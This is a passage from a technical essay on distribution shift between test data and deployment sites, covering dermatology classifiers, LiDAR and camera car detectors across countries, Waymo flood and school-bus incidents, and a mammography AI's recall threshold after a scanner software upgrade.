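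Daneshjou and colleagues acknowledge that their collection is enriched for ambiguous lesions, but reply that an algorithm may well encounter such lesions in practice. That is a fair answer for a tool that helps a dermatologist decide whom to biopsy, but a weaker one for a phone app that people point at any spot they notice.

The comparison between light and dark skin is less affected, because both groups consist of biopsied lesions. But it depends on doctors choosing lesions for biopsy the same way in both groups. If they biopsied dark skin only when a lesion looked alarming, the benign lesions in the dark group would look more like cancers, and every classifier would score lower there. Cancers that nobody biopsied are missing from both groups.

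### Disease mix in 22 clinics

Rikhye, Loh and colleagues reached a different conclusion about skin tone in *Closing the AI generalisation gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences* (2025). Their model, from Google, uses up to six photographs and the answers to 25 questions about the patient to rank 419 possible skin conditions. They tested it on 2,500 cases, minus some exclusions, from 22 clinics around San Francisco that consult Stanford's dermatologists online. Clinicians took about three quarters of the photographs, and patients took the rest.

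The team measured top-3 accuracy, the share of cases in which the model's first three suggestions include the leading diagnosis of a panel of three dermatologists. The model scored 82.6% on held-out cases from its original sources, 73.6% on the clinicians' photographs and 70.7% on the patients'. In a regression, errors were associated with several categories of disease but not with age, sex or skin type. Skin infections were more common at the clinics than in the development data, while eczema, acne and moles were less common.

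The team tested this explanation by resampling the clinics' cases until they had the same mix of conditions as the development data. Accuracy rose to 83.6% on the clinicians' photographs, which closed the gap, and to 79.1% on the patients'. When the team instead resampled the development cases to match the clinics, accuracy fell only to 78.9%, still five points above the original result on the clinicians' photographs.

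If the model were equally accurate on each condition at both places, either adjustment should have closed the gap. One likely reason they gave different results is that resampling the clinics' cases mostly discards conditions that were rare in the development data, while resampling the development data cannot add conditions it lacks. The team also matched the development cases on only 11 broad categories, so the mix within a category could still differ. Disease mix therefore accounts for between four points and all of the nine-point fall on the clinicians' photographs.

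The evidence about skin tone is much weaker because only 63 cases were of skin type V or VI. Accuracy on the clinicians' photographs was 62% for these patients (95% interval 49% to 74%) and 67% for types I and II, according to the supplement to the 2024 preprint by Rikhye and colleagues. The true figure for dark skin could be anywhere from about 18 points lower than for light skin to 8 points higher, so a regression on these cases could easily have missed a large effect.

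### Adapting the model step by step

Rikhye and colleagues then tried to close the gap with progressively more information about the clinics. They set aside a fifth of the cases for adaptation and measured top-3 accuracy on the remainder:

| Change to the model | Clinicians' photographs | Patients' photographs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.6% | 69.7% |
| Recalibrate the scores | 76.8% | 77.8% |
| Retrain on old data, resampled to the clinics' disease mix | 78.1% | 78.4% |
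| Retrain with clinic cases chosen at random | 74.2% | 77.1% |
| Retrain with clinic cases chosen mainly for rarity in the old data | 83.7% | 80.2% |
| The same, with recalibration | 85.3% | 83.1% |
| Retrain only the last layer on such cases, with recalibration | 85.9% | 84.2% |
| Stanford dermatologists, for comparison | 77.8% | 86.8% |

Recalibration divides the model's raw scores by a number called a temperature. Using one temperature for all conditions would not change their ranking, so top-3 accuracy would stay the same. The team fitted a separate temperature for each category of disease, which can move a skin infection above eczema in the ranking. The paper describes this step as needing only the expected mix of conditions, but the team fitted the temperatures on the labelled fifth of the clinics' cases. A clinic that has only a forecast of its disease mix might gain less.

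The most informative comparison is between random and selected cases. Both sets came from the same clinics, so both reflected those clinics' patients, cameras and habits. On the clinicians' photographs, adding random cases to the training data raised accuracy by less than two points, while adding selected cases raised it by eleven. This is good evidence that unfamiliar diseases were the model's main problem on those photographs. On the patients' photographs, random cases raised accuracy by seven points, so something besides rare diseases probably mattered too.

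The last layer turns the network's internal description of a case into scores for the conditions. Retraining only this layer worked as well as retraining the whole network, which suggests that the network could already represent the unfamiliar diseases and only had to learn how to label them. Retraining one layer also takes much less computation, which helps hospitals with limited computing power.

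### A small comparison of the two effects

Kunwor, Poudel and colleagues (2026), in *Disease Burden over Skin Tone*, tried to measure the effects of skin tone and disease with public data. They took a network trained on skin cancer images, two dermatology foundation models (DermLIP and MONET) and a general vision model (DINOv3), froze all four, and trained a simple classifier on each one's output. They used DDI to measure the effect of skin tone and SCIN, a collection made up mostly of rashes, infections and other conditions that are not cancer, to measure the effect of disease.

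Kunwor and colleagues conclude that disease mix matters more than skin tone. They report balanced accuracy, which is the average success rate across classes. The cancer network scored 0.62 on eight classes of familiar lesions and 0.21 on seven disease categories in SCIN. On DDI, its scores for the best and worst skin-tone groups differed by 0.14, and this gap ranged from 0.10 to 0.18 across all four models. The cancer network did worst on the lightest skin-tone group, while DINOv3 did worst on the darkest.

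The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because DDI has two classes, so guessing scores 0.50, whereas guessing among seven categories scores about 0.14. As a share of the range between guessing and a perfect score, the skin-tone gap is over a quarter and the fall on new diseases is about half. For the other three models, the fall from familiar lesions to SCIN was only 0.16 to 0.18, about the same as their skin-tone gaps. The cancer network was trained on dermoscope images, while SCIN contains ordinary photographs, so its fall also reflects the change of camera.

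The skin-tone gap is poorly measured because each group had only 55 to 77 test images, perhaps a quarter of them malignant. With groups that small, the best and worst of the three would differ by roughly 0.12 on average through chance alone, even if the classifier worked equally well on all of them. The study's confidence intervals for the gap all lie above zero, but this isn't evidence of a real gap, because a difference between best and worst can't be negative. Kunwor and colleagues acknowledge that this part of the study lacks statistical power. It can't establish that skin tone has an effect, or that any effect is small.

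There is better evidence that the cancer network barely distinguished the new diseases. For each image, the team measured the share of its ten nearest neighbours in a frozen network's output that had the same label, then subtracted the share expected by chance. The cancer network scored 0.42 on familiar lesions and only 0.06 on SCIN, while DermLIP scored 0.23 on SCIN. The cancer network's problem was therefore more than a lack of labels for the new diseases, and a clinic that retrained only its last layer, as Rikhye and colleagues did, would gain little. With DermLIP, ten labelled examples per category were enough for a balanced accuracy of 0.41.

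### Why the studies disagree

The two larger studies contradict each other less than their conclusions suggest, because they tested different tasks. Daneshjou and colleagues tested whether classifiers can detect cancer, and found that rare diseases and dark skin both made detection harder. Rikhye and colleagues tested whether a model can name any of hundreds of conditions, most of them harmless. A model could recognise eczema equally well on all skin tones and still miss melanomas on dark skin, and those misses would barely change its average score across all conditions.

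The models also differ. Google's was trained on 41,290 cases from several sources, mostly ordinary photographs, and took the patient's skin type as an input. HAM 10000 was trained on about 10,000 dermoscope images. Skin tone may affect a model less when its training is broader.

The source of the reference diagnoses could also hide an effect of skin tone. A panel of dermatologists made the diagnoses from photographs in the Stanford clinics, and a pathologist made them in DDI. If a panel and a model both mistake the same cancer on dark skin for something harmless, the model is scored as correct. Dermatologists' results on DDI suggest that this could happen often enough to matter.

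A 2025 meta-analysis, *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis*, reports an average AUC loss of 0.07 on darker skin. This seems a sensible working estimate for cancer detection, though it is smaller than the gaps of 0.09 to 0.15 in DDI. It does not separate the effect of skin tone from the effects of diseases and cameras that vary with it.

To settle the question, a study would need dark-skinned and light-skinned patients with the same diagnoses, photographed with the same cameras and labelled in the same way. Every suspicious lesion would need a biopsy, and a random sample of the others would need follow-up, so that doctors' choice of lesions did not determine the result. Detecting a fall in sensitivity from 80% to 70% with 80% power would take about 290 cancers in each group, and DDI has 48 on dark skin. The study should then test several models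 on the same images, including some trained on deliberately skewed data. *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts* did something similar, skewing its training data by sex, skin tone and age to study each separately.

Researchers would also have to agree on how to measure skin tone. The Fitzpatrick scale grades how skin responds to ultraviolet light, so two datasets could match on Fitzpatrick type and still differ in the colours the camera records. According to a 2026 review, *Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models*, the scale was never designed as a general scale of skin tone, and comparative studies have questioned its validity and repeatability.

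### The same moles with and without ink

Surgeons often mark a suspicious lesion with a violet pen before removing it. Researchers can easily photograph the same lesion with and without ink, but they can't photograph it on a different skin tone. Winkler and colleagues (2019), in *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, tested how these marks affect a melanoma classifier approved for sale in Europe.

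They photographed 130 lesions, 23 melanomas and 107 benign moles, first without ink and then with it. They also cropped the marked images to remove the ink:

| | Sensitivity | Specificity | False alarms among 107 moles | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ink | 95.7% | 84.1% | 17 | 0.969 |
| Ink | 100% | 45.8% | 58 | 0.922 |
| Ink cropped out | 100% | 97.2% | 3 | 0.993 |

This design can show cause because it compares two photographs of the same lesion. The patient, skin tone, disease and biopsy result are the same in both, so none of them can explain the 41 extra false alarms. The photographs could differ slightly in framing or focus, but such accidental differences would be unlikely to push so many scores in the same direction. In DDI, by contrast, a light-skinned and a dark-skinned patient with the same diagnosis may differ in ways that nobody recorded.

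Cropping gives further support, but it raised specificity above the level for unmarked images, so it must have done more than remove the ink. It may also have removed other distractions or made the lesion larger in the frame.

Winkler and colleagues suggest that the network came to associate ink with cancer because melanomas in its training data carried ink more often than moles did, which would make ink a shortcut. Their experiment cannot confirm this, and outsiders cannot check because the training data are proprietary. In *Skin Deep Unlearning*, Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei showed that such an imbalance can cause these errors. They removed marked benign lesions from a public training set and duplicated marked melanomas, and their network then made similar errors on the same 130 lesions. They could reduce the errors by penalising the network whenever a second classifier could detect ink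 from its internal representation, but this method works only for features that someone has already thought to label.

Rulers in an image can cause more false alarms than ink markings. In a follow-up study, Winkler, Sies and Fink superimposed scale bars on the images and found that four of the bars reduced specificity to between 0% and 43.9%, with no significant change in sensitivity. A clinic that photographs every mole beside a ruler could therefore get false alarms for most of its healthy patients.

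Markings may not affect other networks this way. Daneshjou and colleagues found no correlation between markings and correct classifications for ModelDerm or HAM 10000, and a weak negative correlation (−0.20) for DeepDerm. In DDI, images of dark skin had fewer markings than images of light skin, so markings do not explain DeepDerm's poor results on dark skin.

### Dermoscopes, phones and distance

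A dermoscope shows structures just below the surface of the skin that an ordinary photograph does not. Many public datasets consist of dermoscope images, but patients and family doctors mostly have phones. In *Domain Adaptation for Skin Lesion*, Sultana, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested ways to adapt networks from dermoscope images to ordinary photographs. Methods that used only unlabelled photographs generalised better than methods that used labelled ones. This is surprising because labels add information, but a network may have fitted a small labelled set too closely. Sultana and colleagues caution that tests on limited datasets can give an incomplete picture.

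In the meta-analysis, AUCs were highest in specialist clinics and lowest with smartphones. People who use a phone app also differ from patients referred to a specialist, so the cameras may not explain the gap.

Images from two sites may not match even when both sites use phones. In *DermAI*, Bezerra, Thyago and colleagues (2025) trained several networks on PAD-UFES-20, a public collection of smartphone images. Average accuracy over six types of lesion was 75% on held-out images from that collection and 50% on phone images from a Brazilian university hospital. On DDI it was 17%, no better than random guessing. After the team trained the same designs on the hospital's images, accuracy was 80% at the hospital and 42% on DDI.

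The 80% may be too high because images of the same lesion may be in both the training and test sets. The hospital's collection has 3,401 images of only 200 lesions, an average of 17 each, and Bezerra and colleagues describe no step to keep all images of one lesion in the same set. This problem does not affect the improvement on DDI, where training on the hospital's images together with the better-quality images from the public collection raised accuracy to 57%.

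These phone images also differ in distance, which a description of the camera would miss. The Brazilian hospital's app asks staff to photograph from about 5 cm, while Stanford's staff stood about 15 cm away. A French team led by Julien Anriot and Luc Thomas met a similar problem when it compared three AI systems with 652 physicians on 1,117 cases (Dermatology Times). A foundation model scored 72.2% from images alone and 66.3% when it also received clinical information, while doctors with more than ten years' experience scored 74.2% (HealthDay, *Performance of AI Human Readers Compared for Skin Lesion Diagnosis*). The team thinks the likely explanation is that the model had trained on close-up photographs and the test used more distant ones (quoted in Managed Healthcare Executive, 2026). Testing the model on the same lesions photographed at two distances could confirm this.

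Dermoscopes can also differ from one another. Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei cite work in which networks easily told camera models apart, and they report that training a network to ignore the instrument improved its performance on new datasets. But a new dataset usually includes new diseases too. *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point*, a 2026 review, reports that the best algorithm in a 2019 competition fell from 82.0% balanced accuracy on familiar kinds of image to 58.8% on a set designed to reflect clinical variety. Diagnoses absent from its training data were among the hardest to classify.

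Rikhye and colleagues found no significant difference between photographs taken by clinicians and by patients. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the camera or photographer, because the two groups of patients had different conditions and Stanford's dermatologists found the cases photographed by patients easier. Where the whole panel agreed on the diagnosis, the model scored 82% on the clinicians' photographs and 72% on the patients'. The team knew the make of camera for only about a tenth of the images, too few to rule out an effect.

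Testing a classifier on images of the same lesions taken with different cameras would separate the effect of the camera from that of the disease, as a paired test did for ink. The Interactive Atlas of Dermoscopy, one of the datasets used by Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei, already provides some of these pairs, with a dermoscope image and an ordinary photograph of each of 1,011 lesions.

### Which features to match

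A developer who has to list the features for a safety case cannot just copy the list from another model. Ink strongly affected one network but apparently not two others. Disease mix had the largest effect on a model that names hundreds of conditions, and skin tone had its clearest effect on one that looks for cancer. For ink, rulers, cameras and distance, the developer can photograph the same lesions with and without a change in each, and count how many of the model's answers change. The developer cannot vary skin tone or disease in a patient, so the best available evidence for those is a comparison of similar patients, with enough cases in each group.

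How much a feature matters also depends on how much it differs between the sites. If a new clinic marks 5% more of its moles than were marked in the test set, the European classifier's overall specificity falls by about two points, and the developer might reasonably accept that.

For skin tone, this arithmetic is not enough. Suppose that cancers on dark skin make up 10% of the cancers at a new clinic and none of those in the test set. With DeepDerm's figures from DDI, overall sensitivity would fall from 69% to about 65%, which might be within the tolerance, but the classifier would miss about three quarters of the cancers in dark-skinned patients. A test set with the clinic's proportions would correctly predict the 65%, but a team that reported only the average would not discover the failure on dark skin.

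## Driving perception models in new cities, climates and road systems

Engineers who build automated vehicles have a standard way to list the features that matter at a deployment site, called an operational design domain (ODD). It states the conditions under which a driving system is meant to work. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) quotes the definition from SAE J3016, the main industry standard on driving automation. The definition covers weather and other environmental limits, geography, time of day, and any road or traffic features that must be present or absent.

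The operational design domain (ODD) matters most for robotaxis, because nobody is at the wheel. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, classes its system as SAE Level 4, which means it does all the driving without human intervention, but only in specified areas or conditions. The safety argument therefore depends on the second and third premises of the representativeness argument, that the ODD lists every feature that affects performance and that the data match the road on those features.

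### Combinations of driving conditions

Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance work through the example of a car that parks itself. They start from a hazard, such as failing to detect a pedestrian, and trace it back to the conditions that could cause it. They then divide most of these conditions into ranges. There are two ranges for the car's own lights, five for ambient light, three each for rain, snow and speed, and five for fog. This gives

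2 × 5 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 5 = 1,350

combinations. The car may also be in an open or a closed car park, on a surface that is dry, wet, snowy or gravelly, which raises the number to 10,800.

Suppose a developer spreads 100,000 images evenly over the 1,350 combinations, so that each gets about 74. If the detector succeeds on 90% of the images for one combination, the 95% margin of error for that success rate is about seven percentage points either way.

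Conditions in real driving are much less evenly distributed. Suppose one image in 100 shows heavy rain, one in 200 shows the thickest fog and one in five comes from a dark night. If these conditions were independent, only one image out of the 100,000 would show all three. They aren't independent, so the real number could be higher or lower. Collecting more images helps less than it seems to, because a camera that records ten frames a second takes 600 in a minute of heavy rain, all of the same shower on the same street.

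An easier goal is to cover every pair of ranges, such as heavy rain with high speed. The example has 180 such pairs, and 25 well-chosen images could contain them all. That would reveal some gaps, but not a failure that needs three conditions at once, such as darkness, fog and the car's own headlights reflecting off the fog. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance also fit decision trees to simulated drives to get limits that combine light, fog, sun angle, speed and rain. These limits depend on how realistic the simulator is.

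All of this concerns only the listed features. In the parking example, they cover weather, light, the road and the presence of drivers and pedestrians, but not the size of other cars.

### A German detector on American roads

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Train in Germany, Test in The USA*, studied detectors that locate cars from LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses and returns a cloud of points. They trained the PointRCNN detector on each of five public datasets and tested each trained version on all five. KITTI comes from around Karlsruhe in Germany, Argoverse from Miami and Pittsburgh, nuScenes from Boston and Singapore, Lyft from Palo Alto, and Waymo from Phoenix, Mountain View and San Francisco.

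The detector has to draw a three-dimensional box around each car. The researchers counted a box as correct if its overlap with the true box was above 0.7, where overlap means the volume the two boxes share divided by the total volume they cover. Average precision then combines the share of real cars that the detector finds with the share of its boxes that are correct, on a scale from 0 to 100. These are the scores for the easy cases, which are unobstructed cars within 30 metres:

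| Trained on | KITTI | Argoverse | nuScenes | Lyft | Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 82.5 | 27.7 | 13.3 | 51.8 | 11.9 |
| Argoverse | 33.9 | 57.8 | 21.8 | 67.4 | 40.2 |
| nuScenes | 13.4 | 21.8 | 38.1 | 38.2 | 36.7 |
| Lyft | 39.4 | 45.8 | 23.9 | 87.3 | 64.7 |
| Waymo | 13.1 | 42.6 | 21.6 | 74.5 | 85.3 |

The German-trained detector scored 82.5 on German data and 11.9 on the Waymo data, where a detector trained on Waymo data scored 85.3. A developer with only the German test would have expected a good result in Phoenix.

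Wang and colleagues found that the score of 11.9 came mainly from badly drawn boxes rather than missed cars. When they used KITTI to test detectors trained elsewhere and accepted looser boxes, the scores rose quickly. With a required overlap below about 0.4, these detectors did about as well as the one trained on KITTI.

### Why car size mattered

The average car is 3.89 metres long, 1.62 wide and 1.53 high in KITTI, and 4.80 by 2.11 by 1.79 in the Waymo data. If a detector centres its box perfectly on an average Waymo car but gives it the dimensions of an average KITTI car, the predicted box fits entirely inside the true one. Their overlap is then the ratio of their volumes, 9.6 to 18.1 cubic metres, or 0.53, which is too low to pass the test.

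A LiDAR sensor sees a car from one side, so the detector has to estimate how far the car extends out of view, based on the cars in its training data. Wang and colleagues checked the explanation by giving every detected car its true dimensions, leaving the position and direction of the box unchanged. That raised the German-trained detector's score on the Waymo data from 11.9 to 77.1.

A developer does not know the true size of every car in a new country, but could find the average. The researchers tried several corrections that need less information:

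| Correction | KITTI to Waymo | Waymo to KITTI |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 | 13.1 |
| Add the average size difference to each predicted box | 16.2 | 3.9 |
| Resize the cars in the old training data and retrain | 53.3 | 48.7 |
| Retrain with ten labelled scenes from the new place | 70.9 | 67.0 |
| Give each detected car its true size | 77.1 | 78.2 |
| Train on the new place's data | 85.3 | 82.5 |

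Adding the average difference to each box did little in one direction and did harm in the other. The detector already predicts somewhat larger boxes for larger cars, so a fixed addition can overshoot. Resizing both the boxes and the laser points inside them worked much better, and let the detector relearn how the points relate to the car's size. This closed 56% of the gap between 11.9 and 85.3 without any labelled scenes from the new place, while ten labelled scenes closed 80%.

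After the detector was trained on the resized data, its remaining error was mostly vertical. Measured from above, ignoring height, it scored 84.6, compared with 90.1 for the detector trained on Waymo data.

Most earlier work on adapting driving models dealt with differences in the input, such as image style, and Wang and colleagues note that it rarely discussed object size, though in hindsight car size is an obvious feature to list. The best-selling vehicle in the United States was a pickup truck over five metres long, while in Germany it was the Volkswagen Golf, at about four metres. An ODD also directs attention to the conditions around a vehicle, so a team could have matched weather, light, road type and speed between Karlsruhe and Phoenix and still had this problem with car size. This is a clear counterexample to the second premise.

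The problem was also easy to fix once found. Resizing with average dimensions from car sales figures instead of the datasets gave only slightly worse results.

### Sensors and labels

Size explains less of the loss between American datasets. The average Argoverse car would overlap the average Waymo car by 0.82 if both were perfectly aligned, well above the threshold, yet the Argoverse-trained detector scored 40.2 on Waymo data. Resizing gave smaller gains between American datasets and sometimes made results worse.

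The datasets also use different sensors. KITTI's LiDAR has 64 laser beams and nuScenes' has 32, while Waymo combines five LiDAR units. A car in the Waymo data has about ten times as many points on it as one in nuScenes. Wang and colleagues trained a classifier that identified the dataset almost perfectly from the points on a single car, but they still concluded that differences in car size were the main cause of poor transfer. This agrees with Luu and Tuchinov's brain MRI work, where the strength of a dataset's signature did not explain its failures.

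Sensor quality seems to matter more in testing than in training. The detector trained on nuScenes had a bird's-eye-view score of 73.4 on its own data and 89.0 on Lyft's, so its internal test underestimated its performance at one of its new sites.

Cars in KITTI are 37 centimetres narrower on average than those in the other datasets, whereas sales figures give a difference in average width of 14 centimetres between German and American cars. The researchers suggest that local differences and the age of KITTI, recorded in 2011, may account for part of this discrepancy. Labelling may also contribute, because "car" includes every kind of vehicle in the Waymo dataset, while nuScenes puts some pickup trucks in a separate class.

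These five datasets each have their own sensors and labelling rules, so comparing them can't separate the effect of a change of country from the effect of a change in either. The experiment with true sizes isolates the effect of box size but does not show how much of that effect was due to Germany.

### Later detectors

Car size was still a problem five years later. *CornerPoint3D* (2025) also notes that detectors make errors when the average car size changes, and proposes predicting the nearest corner of a car instead of its centre. That corner is usually visible to the sensor. It is also the part another vehicle is most likely to hit, so an error of 90 centimetres at the far end of a parked car may matter less in practice than it does in the benchmark score.

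Malić, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2025), in *GBlobs*, attribute detection failures at new sites to the coordinates that LiDAR detectors take as input. These detectors usually receive the position of every point relative to the sensor, so they can learn where cars tend to be as well as what they look like. A different coordinate system or sensor mounting height then changes the input even if the cars are identical. Researchers commonly shift whole datasets up or down to compensate. Malić and colleagues instead describe each small cluster of points by its shape and leave out its absolute position.

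This raised average precision for transfer from Waymo to KITTI by more than 21 points over the best earlier method, averaged over cars, pedestrians and cyclists. The gain for transfer from Waymo to nuScenes was small. A Waymo scan has about 160,000 points and a nuScenes scan about 25,000, and the team identifies the move from dense to sparse scans as the main remaining limitation.

Cameras have a similar problem. In *MAGneT-3D*, Kotb, Meier and colleagues (2026) tested detectors that use video from a single camera. Many current designs start from a fixed set of candidate positions learned in training and adjust them slightly for each image. The positions learned from nuScenes lie within its front camera's 70-degree field of view. On the Chinese dataset ONCE, whose camera covers 90 degrees, the detector made most of its predictions within the central 70 degrees and neglected the outer ten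 degrees on each side. The angle of view, which the published road-sign example also leaves out, can therefore affect performance independently of the number of pixels on an object.

Kotb and colleagues replaced the fixed positions with ones that the detector works out from each image. The detector's score, which combines detection with errors in position, size and direction, rose from 12.1% to 18.6% on unseen datasets. The new detector scored 32.9% on held-out nuScenes images. The drop in performance outside the training dataset was still large in August 2026, at least for a detector that uses one camera and is trained on one dataset.

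How much performance a model loses also depends on which two places it moves between. *Robust LIDAR Sensor-to-Sensor Domain Generalization via Accumulated-Point Scene Completion* (2026) trained models to label every laser point as road, vehicle and so on. Transfer between the Waymo and nuScenes datasets was substantially better than transfer involving KITTI, a difference that a single figure for "performance in a new city" would hide.

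### Rain, darkness and floods

Wang's results contain some indirect evidence that a lack of bad weather in training was not the main problem. Lyft's data come from clear days, while the nuScenes and Waymo data both include rain and night. Yet on the Waymo data, the Lyft-trained detector scored 64.7 and the nuScenes-trained detector 36.7. Darkness should also affect LiDAR less than a camera, because LiDAR supplies its own light. But these scores average over all conditions in the test data, so a detector could fail in every rainstorm without lowering its score much.

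A rare condition such as a flood can matter more than average performance. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio reached a flooded road with a 40 mph limit. According to the company's recall filing with the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be impassable, slowed down and drove on. CultureMap San Antonio's *Waymo reboots San Antonio robotaxis after April flooding incident* (2026) reports that the storm swept the car away. Traffic Technology Today describes another empty Waymo car that had to be pulled from high water in the city on 4 April.

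The evidence that this was a failure to transfer to a new climate is weak, even though Waymo had opened to San Antonio passengers only in late February. The recall covered all 3,791 vehicles and every version of the system since March 2022. By Waymo's account, the car recognised the hazard but responded wrongly, and nothing in the filing suggests that it would have responded better to the same water in Phoenix. Perhaps the flaw had existed for four years and came to light because San Antonio has more floods. That would be a failure of the third premise, because the mix of conditions differed. Establishing this would require comparing how often the cars met flooded roads in each city and how often they drove into them.

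Waymo temporarily narrowed the operational design domain (ODD), using weather controls and map changes to exclude conditions with a higher risk of flooding on faster roads. This is a legitimate fix because the company stopped claiming that the cars could handle those conditions, but it works only if the company knows about the water in time. In May, after the change, another car was stranded in Atlanta after a heavy downpour. CultureMap San Antonio reports that by the time passenger service resumed in September, Waymo had adjusted its weather alerts and improved its floodwater detection software.

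Driving systems can also fail in familiar cities when the weather is outside what they can handle. San Francisco was one of Waymo's established markets, with hundreds of vehicles. *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding* (CBS News, 2026) reports that Waymo suspended service across the Bay Area on 18 November 2026 because of heavy rain and local flooding. Campbell (2026), in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, adds that several cars had already caused traffic jams because they could not get through flooded streets.

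### When the correct action changes

Road conventions can require different behaviour at junctions that look the same. This differs from the problem of fog, which changes the image of a stop sign but not the requirement to stop. In most of the United States, a driver may turn right at a red light after stopping, but in New York City this is illegal unless a sign permits it. Traffic drives on the left in Singapore and on the right in Boston, so nuScenes, which includes both cities, mixes two conventions in one dataset. Software that chooses a lane must account for this difference, though a detector that only draws boxes around cars need not.

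This is a concept shift, so reweighting old examples does not help. More training data from many cities could even be harmful if the model cannot identify which city it is in. Developers can handle many such rules directly by storing them with the map and applying the ones for the car's location. They still have to know the rules and check that the car recognises the situations they cover.

Temporary traffic instructions are harder to store than a road's usual rules. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles at the end of November 2026 because cars had entered closed freeway lanes and had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. Both faults involve a barrier or a person overriding the usual rule for a stretch of road. Rivers does not link either fault to driving in a new city.

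### School buses in Atlanta and Austin

American school buses have flashing red lights and an arm with a stop sign that swings out while children get on or off. Texas, like other states, requires drivers to stop and remain stopped. Britain has no such rule, so a system developed there would have to learn to recognize these buses and to stop for them. Waymo's cars had been developed in the United States, and their trouble with school buses had other causes.

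On 22 September 2025 a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped beside a school bus, then drove around its front and along its far side, past children who were getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation in October with the notice *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), in which it judged it highly likely that there had been similar incidents. By then Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week.

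Waymo explained the fault in its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars have a feature that moves them out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. A software release of 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After that, the software sometimes treated a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions. It updated all 3,067 affected vehicles by 17 November.

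On this account, the fault came from a software change rather than a change of location. The August release changed the software in every city at once, so evidence gathered before then no longer applied to the cars on the road. Tests in Atlanta before the launch there would have missed the fault, but a test of the August release in any city with enough school buses might have caught it.

The incidents continued after the update. On 12 January 2026, another Waymo car came upon a school bus in Austin. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent a remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop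 arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus.

The system as a whole failed, but the perception model may not have, since its output led the car to stop and request help. The model might have scored very well in a test on images of school buses. The deployment site also includes the remote assistant's view of the scene, time to answer and knowledge of Texas law, even when the assistant is more than a thousand miles away.

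A letter listed 19 incidents in Austin and included a request that Waymo stop driving at the times when children are usually picked up and dropped off. Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation, cited the letter in a message to Waymo and asked whether the company had done so or planned to. This restriction would narrow the ODD and would be simple to define and check, unlike one that depends on forecasting floods.

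In November 2026 NHTSA began to examine whether the remedy was adequate. Most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo said it had finished the update, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Schools reported 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (2026). Waymo says it has received no school bus citation since March 2026.

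The totals do not show that Austin is harder for the cars than Atlanta. The Austin bus in the January incident had cameras that record vehicles passing the stop arm, and a district with such cameras will find violations that others miss. The cities may also differ in how many Waymo cars they have and how often those cars meet a bus. A fair comparison would need violations per encounter in each city, with the same software and method of detecting violations.

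### Broad training and tests in each city

Broad training can probably remove much of the performance loss that usually comes with a change of city. Malić and colleagues trained detectors on all their datasets except the one used for testing, and their method beat the best earlier one by 17 points on Waymo, 12 on KITTI and 5 on ONCE. Training on data from elsewhere also reduces the amount of local data a developer needs. Wang and colleagues found that detectors pretrained on Lyft or Waymo data needed only 20 labelled German scenes to match one trained from scratch on 500.

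Tests on public datasets probably overstate how much performance a robotaxi company would lose when it expands to a new city. When a detector trained on KITTI is tested on Waymo data, the LiDAR, its mounting position and the labelling rules change along with the country. A company that fits the same sensors to every car and labels all its data the same way avoids most of these differences. It still faces sensor differences when it changes its hardware, and Waymo's fleet already contains two generations of its driving system.

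Broad training can't teach a model a local law that is absent from the data, and a high average score can hide a rare failure. A small test in each city can also miss rare failures. Suppose a system wrongly passes one stopped school bus in 500. A trial with 300 bus encounters would have a 55% chance of recording no violations. To show with 95% confidence that the violation rate is below one in 1,000, a company would need about 3,000 encounters without a violation, and it would need to reassess that result after any software release that could affect the behaviour.

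Repeating the whole test programme in every city would be expensive and could still miss the failures that matter. It seems more sensible to reuse results from other cities for ordinary driving, where sensors and labels stay the same, and to test locally what is likely to differ. Before opening in San Antonio, for example, a company could have used a closed track to stage encounters with flooded roads and with school buses that had their stop arms out, and included its remote assistants in the test. A short comparison of detected and actual vehicle sizes would add little to the cost, and would have caught the problem that Wang and colleagues found.

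## Clinical outcomes, workflow and alarm thresholds as part of the site

The breast screening service in Grampian, in north-east Scotland, upgraded the software on four of its five mammography machines during a screening cycle that ran from 2016 to 2019. Researchers later ran a commercial AI system called Mia on the mammograms of 55,916 women from that cycle. Mia gives each woman a score between 0 and 1 and recommends recalling her for more tests if the score reaches a threshold. The share of women it would have recalled roughly tripled after the upgrade, although Mia itself was unchanged. The upgrade made the fifth premise of the representativeness argument, that the context stays as described, false.

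### New software on the mammography machines

Even before the upgrade, Mia would have recalled 48% of the women at the threshold its maker had set, whereas the service recalled 5%. The maker had trained and tested Mia on images from several manufacturers, including the one that built the Grampian machines, but had not evaluated it on this model of machine. The maker then used some of the Grampian data to calculate a higher threshold.

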